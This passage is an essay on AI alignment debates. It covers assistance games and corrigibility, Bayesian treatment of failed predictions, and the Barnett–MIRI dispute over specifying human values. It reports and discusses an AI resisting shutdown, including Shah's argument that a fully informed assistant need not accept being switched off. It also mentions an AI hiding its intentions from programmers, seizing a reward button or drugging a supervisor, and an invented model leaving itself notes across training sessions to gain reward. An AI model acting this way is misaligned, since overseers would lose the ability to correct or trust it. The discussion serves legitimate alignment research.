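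Neth also considered an AI that mishears. Suppose an assistant thinks a hotel room is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average. Asking first yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the user accepts in the 90% of cases where the room has positive value, which averages 45, and refuses in the rest. If the assistant mistakes yes for no or no for yes with probability e, asking yields 40.5 − 41e. Booking without asking is therefore better if the assistant mishears more than about 1.2% of answers. Neth presented this work at CHAI's annual workshop and thanked the audience there for helpful discussions.

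### Two meanings of corrigibility

In the file example, the assistant is right to bypass the person, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what corrigibility means. Under the criteria MIRI's researchers set out in 2015, a corrigible AI shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and builds only successors that behave the same way. It must do this even if convinced that shutting down would be a mistake, because it may have flaws it cannot detect.

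Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used "corrigible" for robots that let themselves be switched off, and said that uncertainty gives robots a natural incentive to be corrigible. But their robot defers because it can learn from the person's decision, so it loses its reason to defer when it has nothing more to learn. Yudkowsky made this point at the end of the 2022 exchange, saying that even a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that does the right things but does not let anyone shut it down or edit its goals. Russell's published replies do not show that such an AI would accept shutdown once it had nothing more to learn.

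Rohin Shah, who had worked on assistance games at CHAI, accepted that a fully informed assistant would not let people turn it off, and saw nothing wrong with that. He argued that parents who wanted the best for their toddler would not kill themselves just because the toddler, in a fit of anger, wished them dead. He also thought that a well-specified assistant would be slow to decide that it had learned enough. It would have billions of years to use the universe well, so taking a thousand years to learn a single fact about human values would be worthwhile if that fact had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the result.

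By "well-specified", Shah meant an assistant whose designers had got both the range of possible goals and the model of human behaviour exactly right, which he said nobody knows how to do. He acknowledged that a slightly wrong model might still lead to catastrophe, though he doubted that an AI would easily miss the abundant evidence that people do not want to be murdered. When someone replied that the lack of an off switch leaves much less room for error if anyone builds such a system, he agreed. Shah's defence therefore works for assistance games as a description of ideal behaviour, but it gives no reason to omit an off switch from a first attempt at building one.

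*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that the two properties are independent. An AI policy can meet MIRI's criteria for a single decision and still harm people on average, or it can help people on average and violate the criteria. Nayebi's design ranks five goals, with waiting for the person at the top and the task at the bottom, so the AI waits even when it expects a better result from acting alone. In the file example, an assistant that always waited would earn 1 instead of 7/4. MIRI was therefore right that assistance games do not provide corrigibility in its sense, and the 2016 paper claimed too much if readers take "corrigibility" in that sense. Whether an assistant needs that property depends on how likely its designers are to have made a mistake.

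### Whether anyone can build one

The objection that nobody knows how to make a modern AI play an assistance game has weakened since 2022. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. The assistant cannot see the house plan and has to infer it from the person's actions. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments had fewer than 20.

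An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues, who included Russell, then extended AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and a search procedure that plans with these predictions. In simulations, a model of a human builder working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and finished 71% of the house. With the new assistant, the model needed about 158 and finished 80%. The assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

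The Minecraft experiment counters the claim that assistance games and deep learning are incompatible, using the kind of hybrid program that Russell had mentioned. It does not counter Yudkowsky's narrower version, because the Minecraft world is a small grid that the programmers fully specified, and the goal is an arrangement of blocks in it. The assistant also did not have to choose between obeying an off switch and finishing the house, so the experiment does not test the shutdown objection.

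*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for these games. A person and an assistant play many rounds, and only the person knows what they want in each. Over time, their total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. This partly answers the worry that assistance games are too hard to compute. But the person has to follow a prescribed algorithm too. The assistant also sees the true reward after each round, and an AI that could do that would not have MIRI's problem.

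Shah's own doubts were about deep learning. Training searches for a program that scores well, and that program may not reason about what people want in the way an assistance game requires. He moved to other work for that reason, but he did not consider the agenda irrelevant.

Someone had nevertheless cited Shah for that view, writing that Russell's agenda was now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. The links went to Shah's reviews and to comments by Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, but a commenter found that neither supported the claim. Turner's comments criticised assistance games without calling them irrelevant, and Shah's reviews described a paper applying deep reinforcement learning to the same idea. Shah confirmed that he did not hold the view and added that he had co-written a paper using deep learning to solve assistance games. The commenter then asked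 Turner, who said that he did think the agenda was mostly irrelevant, with moderate confidence.

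## How a core belief survives failed predictions

Laidlaw and colleagues' first Minecraft assistant learned to build almost nothing. They blamed the standard training method, kept the assistance game and succeeded with another method. If the second attempt had failed too, they could have blamed the method again, and it is fair to ask how many failures it would have taken to cast doubt on the assistance game itself.

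A failed prediction does not show whether the core or an auxiliary assumption is false. This point of Lakatos's goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who made it in 1906, and philosophers call it the Duhem problem. In a passage quoted in Mayo's *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), Duhem added that a physicist who blames one assumption is implicitly trusting all the others, so the conclusion is only as sound as that trust. The physicist therefore needs a reason beyond the failure itself to decide where the error is.

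There are usually many auxiliaries to choose from. The psychologist Paul Meehl sorted them in a 1990 paper, which *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) summarises. They include supplementary theories, assumptions about the instruments, the assumption that nothing else is interfering, and the assumption that the experimenters did what they reported. A set of auxiliaries can be fairly doubtful even when each one is likely to be true. If a prediction needs five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

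### Dividing the blame

Bayesian philosophers treat probabilities as degrees of belief and use Bayes' rule to divide the blame. The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A core with probability 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, and an observation E changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(E if the core is true) / P(E if the core is false).

*The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter, describes how Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied this to Prout's claim that atomic weights are whole numbers. Chemists had measured chlorine's atomic weight at 35.83, but Prout's claim required 36. The auxiliary assumption was that their measurements were accurate enough to give the exact figure. Howson and Urbach judged that chemists like Prout were fairly certain of the core claim and only somewhat confident in the auxiliary, so they assigned probabilities of 0.9 to the core and 0.6 to the auxiliary.

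We treat the core and the auxiliary as independent. If both are true, the reading of 35.83 has probability 0. If either is false, the reading is still improbable, because the chemists could have obtained many other numbers. We assign it a probability of 0.02 if only the auxiliary is false and 0.01 if the core is false. The first is higher because a slightly faulty measurement should still give a value near 36.

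| Core | Auxiliary | Probability before | Probability of the reading | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

The products add up to 0.0082, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the core falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while that of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.073. A chemist with these beliefs would be right to keep Prout's claim and distrust the measurements.

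The reading has probability 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 if the core is true and 0.01 if it is false, so the failure multiplies the odds on the core by 0.8. If the chemist replaces the auxiliary with a new one, also with probability 0.6, and the next prediction fails in the same way, the odds fall by another fifth. From starting odds of 9 to 1, the core's probability is still about 75% after five failures. It takes ten failures to bring the core below even odds, since 9 × 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.97.

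Confidence in the core belief falls this slowly only because the auxiliary assumptions are doubtful. If the auxiliary assumption had started at 95% probability, a single failed prediction would have multiplied the odds of the core belief by 0.1, lowering its probability to 47%.

### Whether a rival explains the failure

Howson and Urbach followed the philosopher Jon Dorling, who published a calculation of this kind in 1979. Dorling also started with probabilities of 0.9 for the core and 0.6 for the auxiliary, but his core ended at about 0.897 and his auxiliary at 0.003.

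Dorling's example was the moon, which appeared to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers celebrated. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, so the same observations now contradicted the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter.

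Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that astronomers were rational to keep believing Newton's theory because nearly every serious rival had the same difficulty explaining the moon's motion. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the belief astronomers gave to rivals went to theories that could explain it without tidal friction or something similar. On that estimate, each such failure multiplies the odds on the core theory by 100/103, and it would take 75 of them to bring the odds below even.

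The result reverses when a rival theory predicts what the core got wrong. If we keep the starting probabilities from Prout's case but give the contrary observation a probability of 0.5 when the core is false, the core's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.13, while the auxiliary's falls only from 0.6 to 0.52. Dorling thought Marx's theory was in this position, because most rival theories had led people to expect the rise in workers' living standards that contradicted his prediction.

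### Vague cores and surprising successes

Some core beliefs are too vague to face this danger. One example is the belief that advanced AI will bring serious challenges. Nearly any course of events is about as likely if this is true as if it is false, so the ratio in the formula stays close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

A core belief that no result could count against can't gain support from any result either. The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 whether the belief is true or false, so if the belief makes one outcome more likely, it must make some other outcome less likely. That other outcome would count against the belief.

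A precise core can recover from many failures with one success. Suppose the core and a new auxiliary, again with probability 0.6, together imply something that would otherwise have a 5% chance of happening. If it happens, the odds are multiplied by

(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05) / 0.05 = 12.4,

which more than makes up for eleven failures at 0.8 each. A core that ten failures had reduced to 49% would return to 92%.

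Dorling calculated in the same way that Laplace's apparent success raised the core's probability from 0.9 to 0.996. It would take more than a hundred failures like the one Adams uncovered to cancel that increase. This supports Lakatos's view that a programme can go through long stretches of failure if it sometimes predicts something surprising. But Dorling wrote the 1979 paper to attack what he saw as Lakatos's casual attitude to refutations. According to *The Duhem Problem*, he thought the attitude justified only if the core was already much more likely than not and no plausible rival could readily explain the failure.

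### Objections to the calculation

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem", in which someone who knows how a historical episode ended looks for probabilities that produce that ending. If a scientist swapped the roles of the core and the auxiliary in every probability, the same arithmetic would give the opposite verdict. Mayo therefore concludes that Duhem's problem returns as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

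The figure of 0.9 is hard to justify even for Prout's hypothesis. It may describe how confident English chemists were at the time, but *The Duhem Problem* points out that chemists on the Continent were always sceptical. It also leaves a probability of only 0.1 for all rival hypotheses combined, including those nobody has thought of yet.

Bayesians have replied that the starting point matters less as evidence comes in, because people with different initial beliefs will converge. This can take a long time. Suppose one researcher starts out 90% confident in a core belief and another 50%, and both see the same five failed predictions, each of which multiplies the odds that the belief is true by 0.8. They end up at about 75% and 25%. Both have reasoned correctly, though each may think the other is stubborn.

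A second dispute is over whether the calculation should include the probabilities of the observation at all. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed isolating the effect of learning that the core and the auxiliary are not both true, for cases in which the observation has no other bearing on them. In Prout's case this means deleting the first row of the table and rescaling the others, which gives the core a probability of 0.36/0.46, or 0.78. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification was far stronger than it appeared. Strevens replied that they had misinterpreted his central claim.

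The choice makes a large difference when the auxiliary starts out more probable than the core. Each cell below gives the final probability of the core, then that of the auxiliary.

| What the calculation uses | Core 0.9, auxiliary 0.6 | Core 0.6, auxiliary 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they are not both true | 0.78, 0.13 | 0.13, 0.78 |
| The figures for Prout's case | 0.88, 0.07 | 0.23, 0.69 |
| Dorling's figures for the moon | 0.90, 0.003 | 0.56, 0.07 |

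In the first two rows, swapping the starting probabilities makes the failed prediction count mostly against the core. In the moon's case it still counts mostly against the auxiliary, because Newton's rivals needed to drop the same auxiliary. Dorling therefore rejected the general rule that a failed prediction counts least against the most probable hypothesis. For a real failure, it seems wiser to follow Fitelson and Waterman and ask what else we can learn from the observation, above all whether it favours a rival.

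Mayo proposes looking for evidence about the auxiliary that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the core. Having positive grounds to think an auxiliary is false is different from merely being unable to rule out that it is false, because in the second case nobody can yet say where the error is. Dorling's 0.003 amounts to near certainty that tidal friction mattered, but Mayo thinks the moon's motion alone justified only suspending judgement, so a scientist who wanted to go further would have to study the tides.

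Given this objection, the calculation can show that keeping a core belief after several failed predictions is consistent with good reasoning. It can also show which beliefs someone needs in order to keep it, but not that those beliefs are reasonable.

### Meehl's rule

Meehl's test for whether confidence in a core is reasonable can be applied before anything goes wrong. He held that defending a core by adjusting its auxiliary hypotheses is worthwhile only if the theory is not plainly degenerating and already has "money in the bank", meaning that it has correctly predicted things that would be very improbable if it were false. He called these "damn strange coincidences".

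He illustrated this with the weather. A theory that predicts some rain next April gains no support when it rains. If it correctly names the five days on which it will rain, it gains a good deal of support, and even more if it also gives the correct amount for each day.

A near miss can also support a theory. *Appraising and Amending Theories* gives the example of a quantity that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One theory predicts only that it is above 0, while another predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3. The measured value is 0.4. Only the first prediction was correct, but Meehl would take the second theory more seriously, because it ruled out nine-tenths of the range and missed by only a twentieth of it.

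A theory usually gains little support from correctly predicting only the direction of an effect. When Meehl and a colleague, David Lykken, tested every pair in a large set of psychological variables, 92% of the pairs showed a statistically significant relationship. They even found one between boys' favourite workshop courses at school and the branch of the Lutheran church they belonged to. When so many variables are related, a false theory that predicts some relationship between two of them will usually pass the test. Similarly, if most changes to training raise a model's safety score a little, a false theory that predicts a new training method will raise the score would usually pass too.

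Meehl's rule fits the Bayesian calculation well. A core belief with a justified probability of 0.9 stays above even odds through nine failures like those in Prout's case, while one that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.44 after the first.

The rule is hard on young programmes, including most alignment agendas, because they have had no chance to build a track record. But Meehl was asking when to defend a theory, and people can work on an idea without being confident in it, as Lakatos also held. *The Duhem Problem* notes that James Clerk Maxwell kept developing theories he knew had done badly in tests, hoping they would eventually succeed.

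### Telling a reasonable retreat from a rescue

Meehl wrote that nobody had given clear rules for choosing which auxiliary to change, and he offered only rough guidelines. He wanted the changes to draw on the theory's own ideas and to lead to new predictions that succeed. He also warned against "gerrymandering", by which he meant fitting the excuses to the failures while leaving the successes untouched. Together with the points made by Dorling and Mayo, this suggests six questions to ask when proponents keep their core after a failure:

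1. Had the core already made risky predictions that came true?
2. Is there evidence against the blamed assumption apart from the failure itself?
3. Would a plausible rival have led people to expect the failure?
4. Does the repair follow from the core's own ideas and predict something new that could turn out false?
5. Would the same excuse, applied consistently, also cancel the core's earlier successes?
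6. Do the proponents admit the failure and lower their confidence, even if only slightly?

In this invented example, a group's core belief is that a model rewarded only for what happens in the next 20 steps will never plan further ahead than that. The group once predicted that such a model would work for a reward 20 steps away but ignore the same reward at 21 steps, while sceptics expected its effort to decline gradually with distance. The group's prediction was correct. An observer who began at even odds, and thought this result nine times as likely if the core belief was true than if it was false, now gives the belief a probability of 0.9.

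In a later test, the model spends effort in one session on preparations that are useful hundreds of steps later, in another session. The group blames its assumption that nothing carries over between training sessions, to which the observer had given a probability of 0.6. The observer thinks the behaviour is impossible if both the core belief and this assumption are true, and otherwise gives it a probability of 0.5. The observer's probability for the core belief therefore falls to 0.78, and the group should say that its own confidence has fallen too.

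To answer the second question, the observer checks the training records. If they show that nobody emptied a folder between sessions, so that the model earned rewards by leaving itself notes, the assumption was false and the observer can return to 0.9. If the records reliably show that nothing carried over, the assumption was true and the core must be false.

Suppose the folder was there. The group now predicts that a model retrained without it will stop preparing for later sessions. This follows from the core, because without the folder the model can no longer get more reward by planning further ahead. A rival view is that models learn long-range planning from their initial training text, and that a limit on rewards does not remove it. The observer therefore gives the behaviour an 80% chance of continuing if the core is false, but only a 5% chance if the core is true, in case something else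 carries over between sessions. The observer's confidence in the core rises to 98% if the behaviour stops and drops to 36% if it continues.

The group could instead have said that the model had never "really" acquired a short horizon, citing only that it planned ahead. They could have said this without inspecting the training records, and it would have given them no prediction about the retrained model. The excuse would fit any failure, because every model that planned too far ahead would fall outside the claim. The early test would then not have put the core belief at risk either, since the group could have dismissed a model that worked for a reward at 21 steps in the same way. The observer would have had no reason to move from even odds to 0.9.

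## The dispute over what MIRI claimed about specifying human values

Before asking whether people responded reasonably to a failed prediction, one has to establish that they made it. In 2023 several people argued that MIRI's researchers had made a prediction and that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, had contradicted it. The researchers replied that their critics had misread them.

MIRI is a small non-profit organisation in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For most of its history, its staff worked on mathematical theory about how to design an AI that reliably does what its makers want, and they came to think this extremely hard. The dispute turned on three claims that are easy to confuse:

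- **Understanding:** an AI will not understand human values.
- **Specification:** people cannot write down, or extract from data, a usable function that captures human values.
- **Caring:** an AI will not come to care about human values, even if it understands them.

A con artist understands what the victim wants but does not care about it. People can consult a specification by describing an outcome and getting back a judgement of how good it is. The con artist's understanding is no use for this, because the con artist may lie or refuse to answer.

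### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had made the specification claim but never the understanding claim, and that GPT-4 was evidence against the specification claim. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when that differed from their literal words. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and trust its answer about as much as an ordinary person's. He argued only that MIRI should now think alignment easier than it had before, not that alignment was easy or that GPT-4 cared about human values. After publication, he added a warning at the top of the post that he is "not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values".

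His oldest evidence came from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which describes a hypothetical device called an Outcome Pump. The device resets time with a probability that depends on what happens. If an outcome would normally have probability p, and the device resets time with probability r when it occurs, its final probability is proportional to p × (1 − r). For example, a fair coin with a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails lands tails 99 times in 100.

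In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building. You set the device so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Barnett thought the problem was how to include all the judgements you would make in the wish. Since an ordinary person's brain already contains those judgements, he thought a function as good as an ordinary person's judgement should count as a solution.

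Barnett also cited a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky explained why alignment is hard with a fable about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. In a paper on value learning from the same year, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. Later in the talk, he said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and correctly connecting the result to the part of the AI that chooses actions. Barnett read this as describing two separate problems, specification and caring.

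### Yudkowsky's and Soares's replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He said that when MIRI's researchers wrote about the complexity of wishes, they always meant that it was hard to get something complex into an AI's preferences, not into its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need good bearings, but having them should not make anyone much more hopeful of building one.

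Barnett replied that Yudkowsky was arguing against a stereotyped opponent. Barnett had explicitly denied holding the view Yudkowsky was refuting, and he could quote the denial from his post. He was right about this, but the point about ball bearings also applies to what he did claim, because Yudkowsky would presumably say the same of a usable specification.

Soares had already written that the "lion's share" of the problem was pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. He also recalled people arguing that an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing people, and that the hard part was making it care. Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger pointed out that the 2016 paper supports this, since its abstract warns that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them.

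In one reader's summary of the remaining dispute, Yudkowsky thinks human values are too complex for an AI to end up with them by chance, and Barnett replies that a program can now refer to them with one short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. Someone else objected that an instruction to dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks the telephone made alignment easier. A defender of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. That is a real advantage, but somebody would still have to make the AI act on the answers.

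### Bensinger's answer to the quotations

Bensinger wrote that if people suspected MIRI of revising its history, a detailed reply to Barnett's quotations would be more convincing than further assurances about what its researchers used to think. His answers were strongest where Barnett had taken a phrase out of context.

The sentence about extracting preferences is the clearest case. In Soares's paper, the difficulty is finding the part of an AI's model of the world that represents a person's preferences, connecting the AI's goals to it, and keeping that connection working as the model changes. In the paper's example, programmers want an AI to make diamonds, so they write a tool that finds carbon atoms in its model. If the model later represents matter as protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, the tool may find no carbon. GPT-4's answers to ethical questions do not show that anyone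 can locate a person's preferences in an AI's model and keep the AI's goals connected to them.

Bensinger noted that the AI in the smiles fable speaks English and asks whether it may inject people with heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for giving drugs, it looks for ways to make brains produce their own opiates. It also hides its intentions because it realises that the programmers would object, so it understands people quite well. Bensinger took the moral to be that goals which look harmless can fail when a powerful AI pursues them hard. That is a fair reading, but the fable also supports Barnett on specification, because the programmers repeatedly fail to write down what they want.

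Bensinger described the cauldron as a toy problem. Filling a cauldron seems simple, but nobody could formally describe an agent that would predictably do it without serious side effects. MIRI's researchers hoped this contrast would annoy a mathematician into finding such a description. They were not asking when a neural network would manage to fill a bucket. Another commenter remembered this differently, saying MIRI had repeatedly claimed that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do simple everyday tasks without it wanting to take over the world. Bensinger worked on the write-ups and is a good witness to their purpose, but his account still confirms that MIRI considered formally specifying even a small task an unsolved problem.

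Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" is the source of a phrase people often use to summarise MIRI's position. Barnett pointed out that the AI in the essay does care about the goal its programmers wrote, and pursues it too literally. Bensinger agreed, said that some of the essay's points seemed false or confusingly written, and noted that he had posted it before he worked at MIRI.

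Bensinger also asked what problem an AI judge would solve, given that an AI could already ask a person. Barnett said having the function in a computer was much more valuable. Once Bensinger understood that Barnett meant a function people could consult, he said he did not think MIRI had ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett then quoted Arbital's page on fully updated deference, the objection to assistance games discussed earlier. The page describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns our true values, and says having one "probably solves the whole problem". It treats finding a rule for learning such values as an unsolved problem.

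### Yudkowsky's 2024 note

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he once thought superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the essay's example is not literally about an AI, and that its point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce all our judgements.

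The note is correct about the example. The Outcome Pump has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so it cannot misunderstand anyone. One reader still found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI. The note does not quite deny this, since it says the point matters to a larger argument about what a superintelligence must want.

In a longer explanation the same year, Yudkowsky put the point in terms of information, saying that perhaps 13,333 yes-or-no facts have to get into an AI's preferences. He did not think the exact number mattered, as long as it was between a hundred and a billion. He said the essay leaves open how hard that is, and that its argument is consistent with people simply typing in 13,333 answers.

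Barnett replied that this was not his complaint, and that he disputed only MIRI's use of the essay's conclusion, not the conclusion itself. Yudkowsky then addressed Barnett's actual claim. He accepted that a perfect judge of outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, but thought they would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI aim at anything. For example, if the judge were a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, since evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it and simpler AI tools could help them.

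### Who was attacking a straw man

Several readers thought that the two sides were refuting positions nobody held. One of them listed distorted and real versions of each side's view. In the distorted versions, MIRI thinks an AI will be unable to answer whether you should ruin a new suit to save a drowning child, and Barnett thinks that MIRI believed this. In the real versions, MIRI thinks a superintelligence will know what people want but not care, and Barnett thinks the human value function is not that hard to specify. The reader still got Barnett slightly wrong by describing him as arguing that human values are relatively simple, which Barnett said elsewhere was not a large part of his post.

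Another reader thought the replies had not misrepresented Barnett very badly. The reader took Barnett to be saying, in effect, that MIRI had thought it would be hard to build an AI that both understands human values as well as GPT-4 and answers roughly as honestly. The reader thought none of Barnett's quotations showed that MIRI had believed this, but admitted overlooking the part about honest answers the first time. A later reviewer blamed MIRI's side for attacking claims Barnett had not made, while another blamed Barnett's confrontational tone. Barnett wrote a year later that he had been "too careless" with his language and that people had misread him in a predictable way.

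The post also changed while people were arguing about it. When Yudkowsky replied, the post described the problem as specifying a function that reflects human values with high fidelity. The current version describes it as specifying a utility function "that can be optimized safely", which is much more demanding. Barnett also added that GPT-4 carries out people's instructions as they intended. A reader who compares the current post with the 2023 replies may wrongly think that the people replying ignored sentences that were not there yet.

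### What the dated texts show

People's memories of what they believed a decade ago are weak evidence, whichever side they favour. A better method is to state the disputed claim in one sentence and look for it in texts written before the event that supposedly refuted it, reading the passage around each quotation. The kind of text also matters, because a parable allows more readings than a list of open problems, in which researchers have to say what they think is unsolved.

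No text that either side produced contains the understanding claim, and several contradict it, so a critic who attributes the claim to MIRI is attacking a straw man.

MIRI's research agendas show that its researchers did make a specification claim. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) lists three "formidable challenges": building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, making it cooperate when its programmers correct it, and answering the question "How can we formally specify beneficial goals?" *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists specifying the right kind of objective function as one of two major technical obstacles. These documents are better evidence for Barnett than the parables are, because they treat specifying goals as a separate problem from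 getting an AI to pursue them.

Bensinger said that from 2014 MIRI had used "value specification" to mean whatever would remain unsolved if one could build an AI that reliably maximised the amount of diamond. He said MIRI had thought this a "smallish but nontrivial" part of alignment. The 2014 agenda is consistent with that, since only one of its six research topics concerns value specification. But Soares and Fallenstein chose topics on which they could make progress at the time, so the number of topics is weak evidence of how hard they thought each one was. They also called a solution to value learning "vital".

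The terms were loose. Bensinger had objected that in the cauldron talk Soares spoke of "value learning", not "value specification". But the section later headed "Value Specification" was titled "The Value Learning Problem" in an earlier version of the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, so the difference in wording proves little. Yudkowsky's three-sentence definition of the *Value identification problem* (2015) uses the phrase "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent", which, as Bensinger noted, could refer to the agent's beliefs or to its goals.

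The texts leave open how good a specification had to be. A weaker standard requires it to agree with ordinary people about ordinary outcomes, while a stronger one requires it to remain right when a powerful AI searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a terrible plan that a judge mistakenly scores above every good one. Someone who asks the judge about a single plan is misled 0.01% of the time. An AI that scores 100,000 independent plans and carries out the highest-scoring one will choose a terrible plan with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

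GPT-4 came close to a specification in the weaker sense. Most of MIRI's texts concern the stronger sense, and GPT-4's good answers are only modest evidence about that. Barnett thought the stronger standard was unreasonably high and did not fit Yudkowsky's other writing, such as his claim that even getting an AI not to kill everyone was too much to ask of current methods. John Wentworth, who wrote one of the most detailed replies explaining MIRI's thinking, answered that the same difficulty applies to modest goals. He argued that people's answers to questions about corrigibility are not the same as corrigibility, and that an AI that optimised hard for approving answers would still be dangerous.

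Arbital's *Complexity of value* contains some of the strongest textual support for Barnett's position, saying that it is hard to make AI do the right thing because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". But its stated thesis is that there is no simple goal programmers could write in directly, and it predicts that AI will have to learn values instead. GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it is not a counterexample to that thesis. Barnett himself said that the complexity of value implies little beyond the need for AI to learn values.

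GPT-4 does bear on some of the page's other claims, which concern learning. The page warns that an AI trained to behave well on a small but varied set of moral problems may fail on the next one. It also suggests that if an exact description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it. GPT-4 handled unfamiliar moral questions better than these warnings would probably have led a reader to expect, though it had learned from far more than a small set of problems. Arbital also advises suspicion of an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere, since it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. MIRI's refusal to treat good answers as proof of caring therefore predates GPT-4.

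MIRI's replies contain a correction, a change of view and some retreat. MIRI pointed out that nobody there expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, though Barnett had not said otherwise. The change of view was about timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a commenter's remark that controlling the earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, but Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected language ability to arrive so early. The timing matters because developers can use an AI's understanding of values in its training only if that understanding arrives before the AI becomes too dangerous to train. Bensinger retreated when he said that a usable value function was never an important part of the problem. This is defensible if he meant the weaker kind of function, which MIRI seems hardly to have considered, but hard to reconcile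 with the 2014 and 2016 agendas if he also meant the stronger kind.

### A premise and the whole argument

Much of the confusion came from treating a premise as if it were the whole argument. MIRI's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence will pursue whatever goals it ends up with.
2. Only goals containing a lot of specific information about human values would lead to a future that people would accept.
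3. Nobody knows how to put chosen information into an AI's goals.
4. So, by default, a superintelligence will not have goals that people would accept.

The 2007 essay supports premise 2 and does not address premise 3. Barnett's evidence concerns getting the information into a usable form, a further difficulty that MIRI's agendas had added. Removing that difficulty leaves fewer problems to solve but does not refute the conclusion. Equally, MIRI's researchers could not answer Barnett by showing that the conclusion still followed, because he had not denied it.

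Even premise 2 may matter less than MIRI's writings suggest. One commenter pointed out that if an AI's goals depended partly on luck, a simple target would be nearly as hopeless as a complex one. The chance of hitting a particular string of 13,333 bits at random is about 1 in 10⁴⁰¹⁴, but for 100 bits it is still only about 1 in 10³⁰. Complexity makes a practical difference only if developers can control some of an AI's goals but not all.

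That leaves premise 3, on which the caring claim depends. GPT-4's behaviour might count against it, since models trained to follow instructions both understand them and carry them out. One commenter asked how Yudkowsky knew that GPT-4 predicted human preferences without sharing them, and what evidence could distinguish the two. Barnett suggested that problems with misinterpreted wishes might be meant to appear only in much more capable systems. Even then, he proposed, two observations might count against the theory. The first was an AI that roughly matched a top human at long computer tasks, could pursue goals for months, followed instructions as intended and let people shut it down. The second was AI doing so much of the world's science that shops sold artificial strawberries identical to real ones down to the cell, with everyone still alive.

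### The argument since 2025

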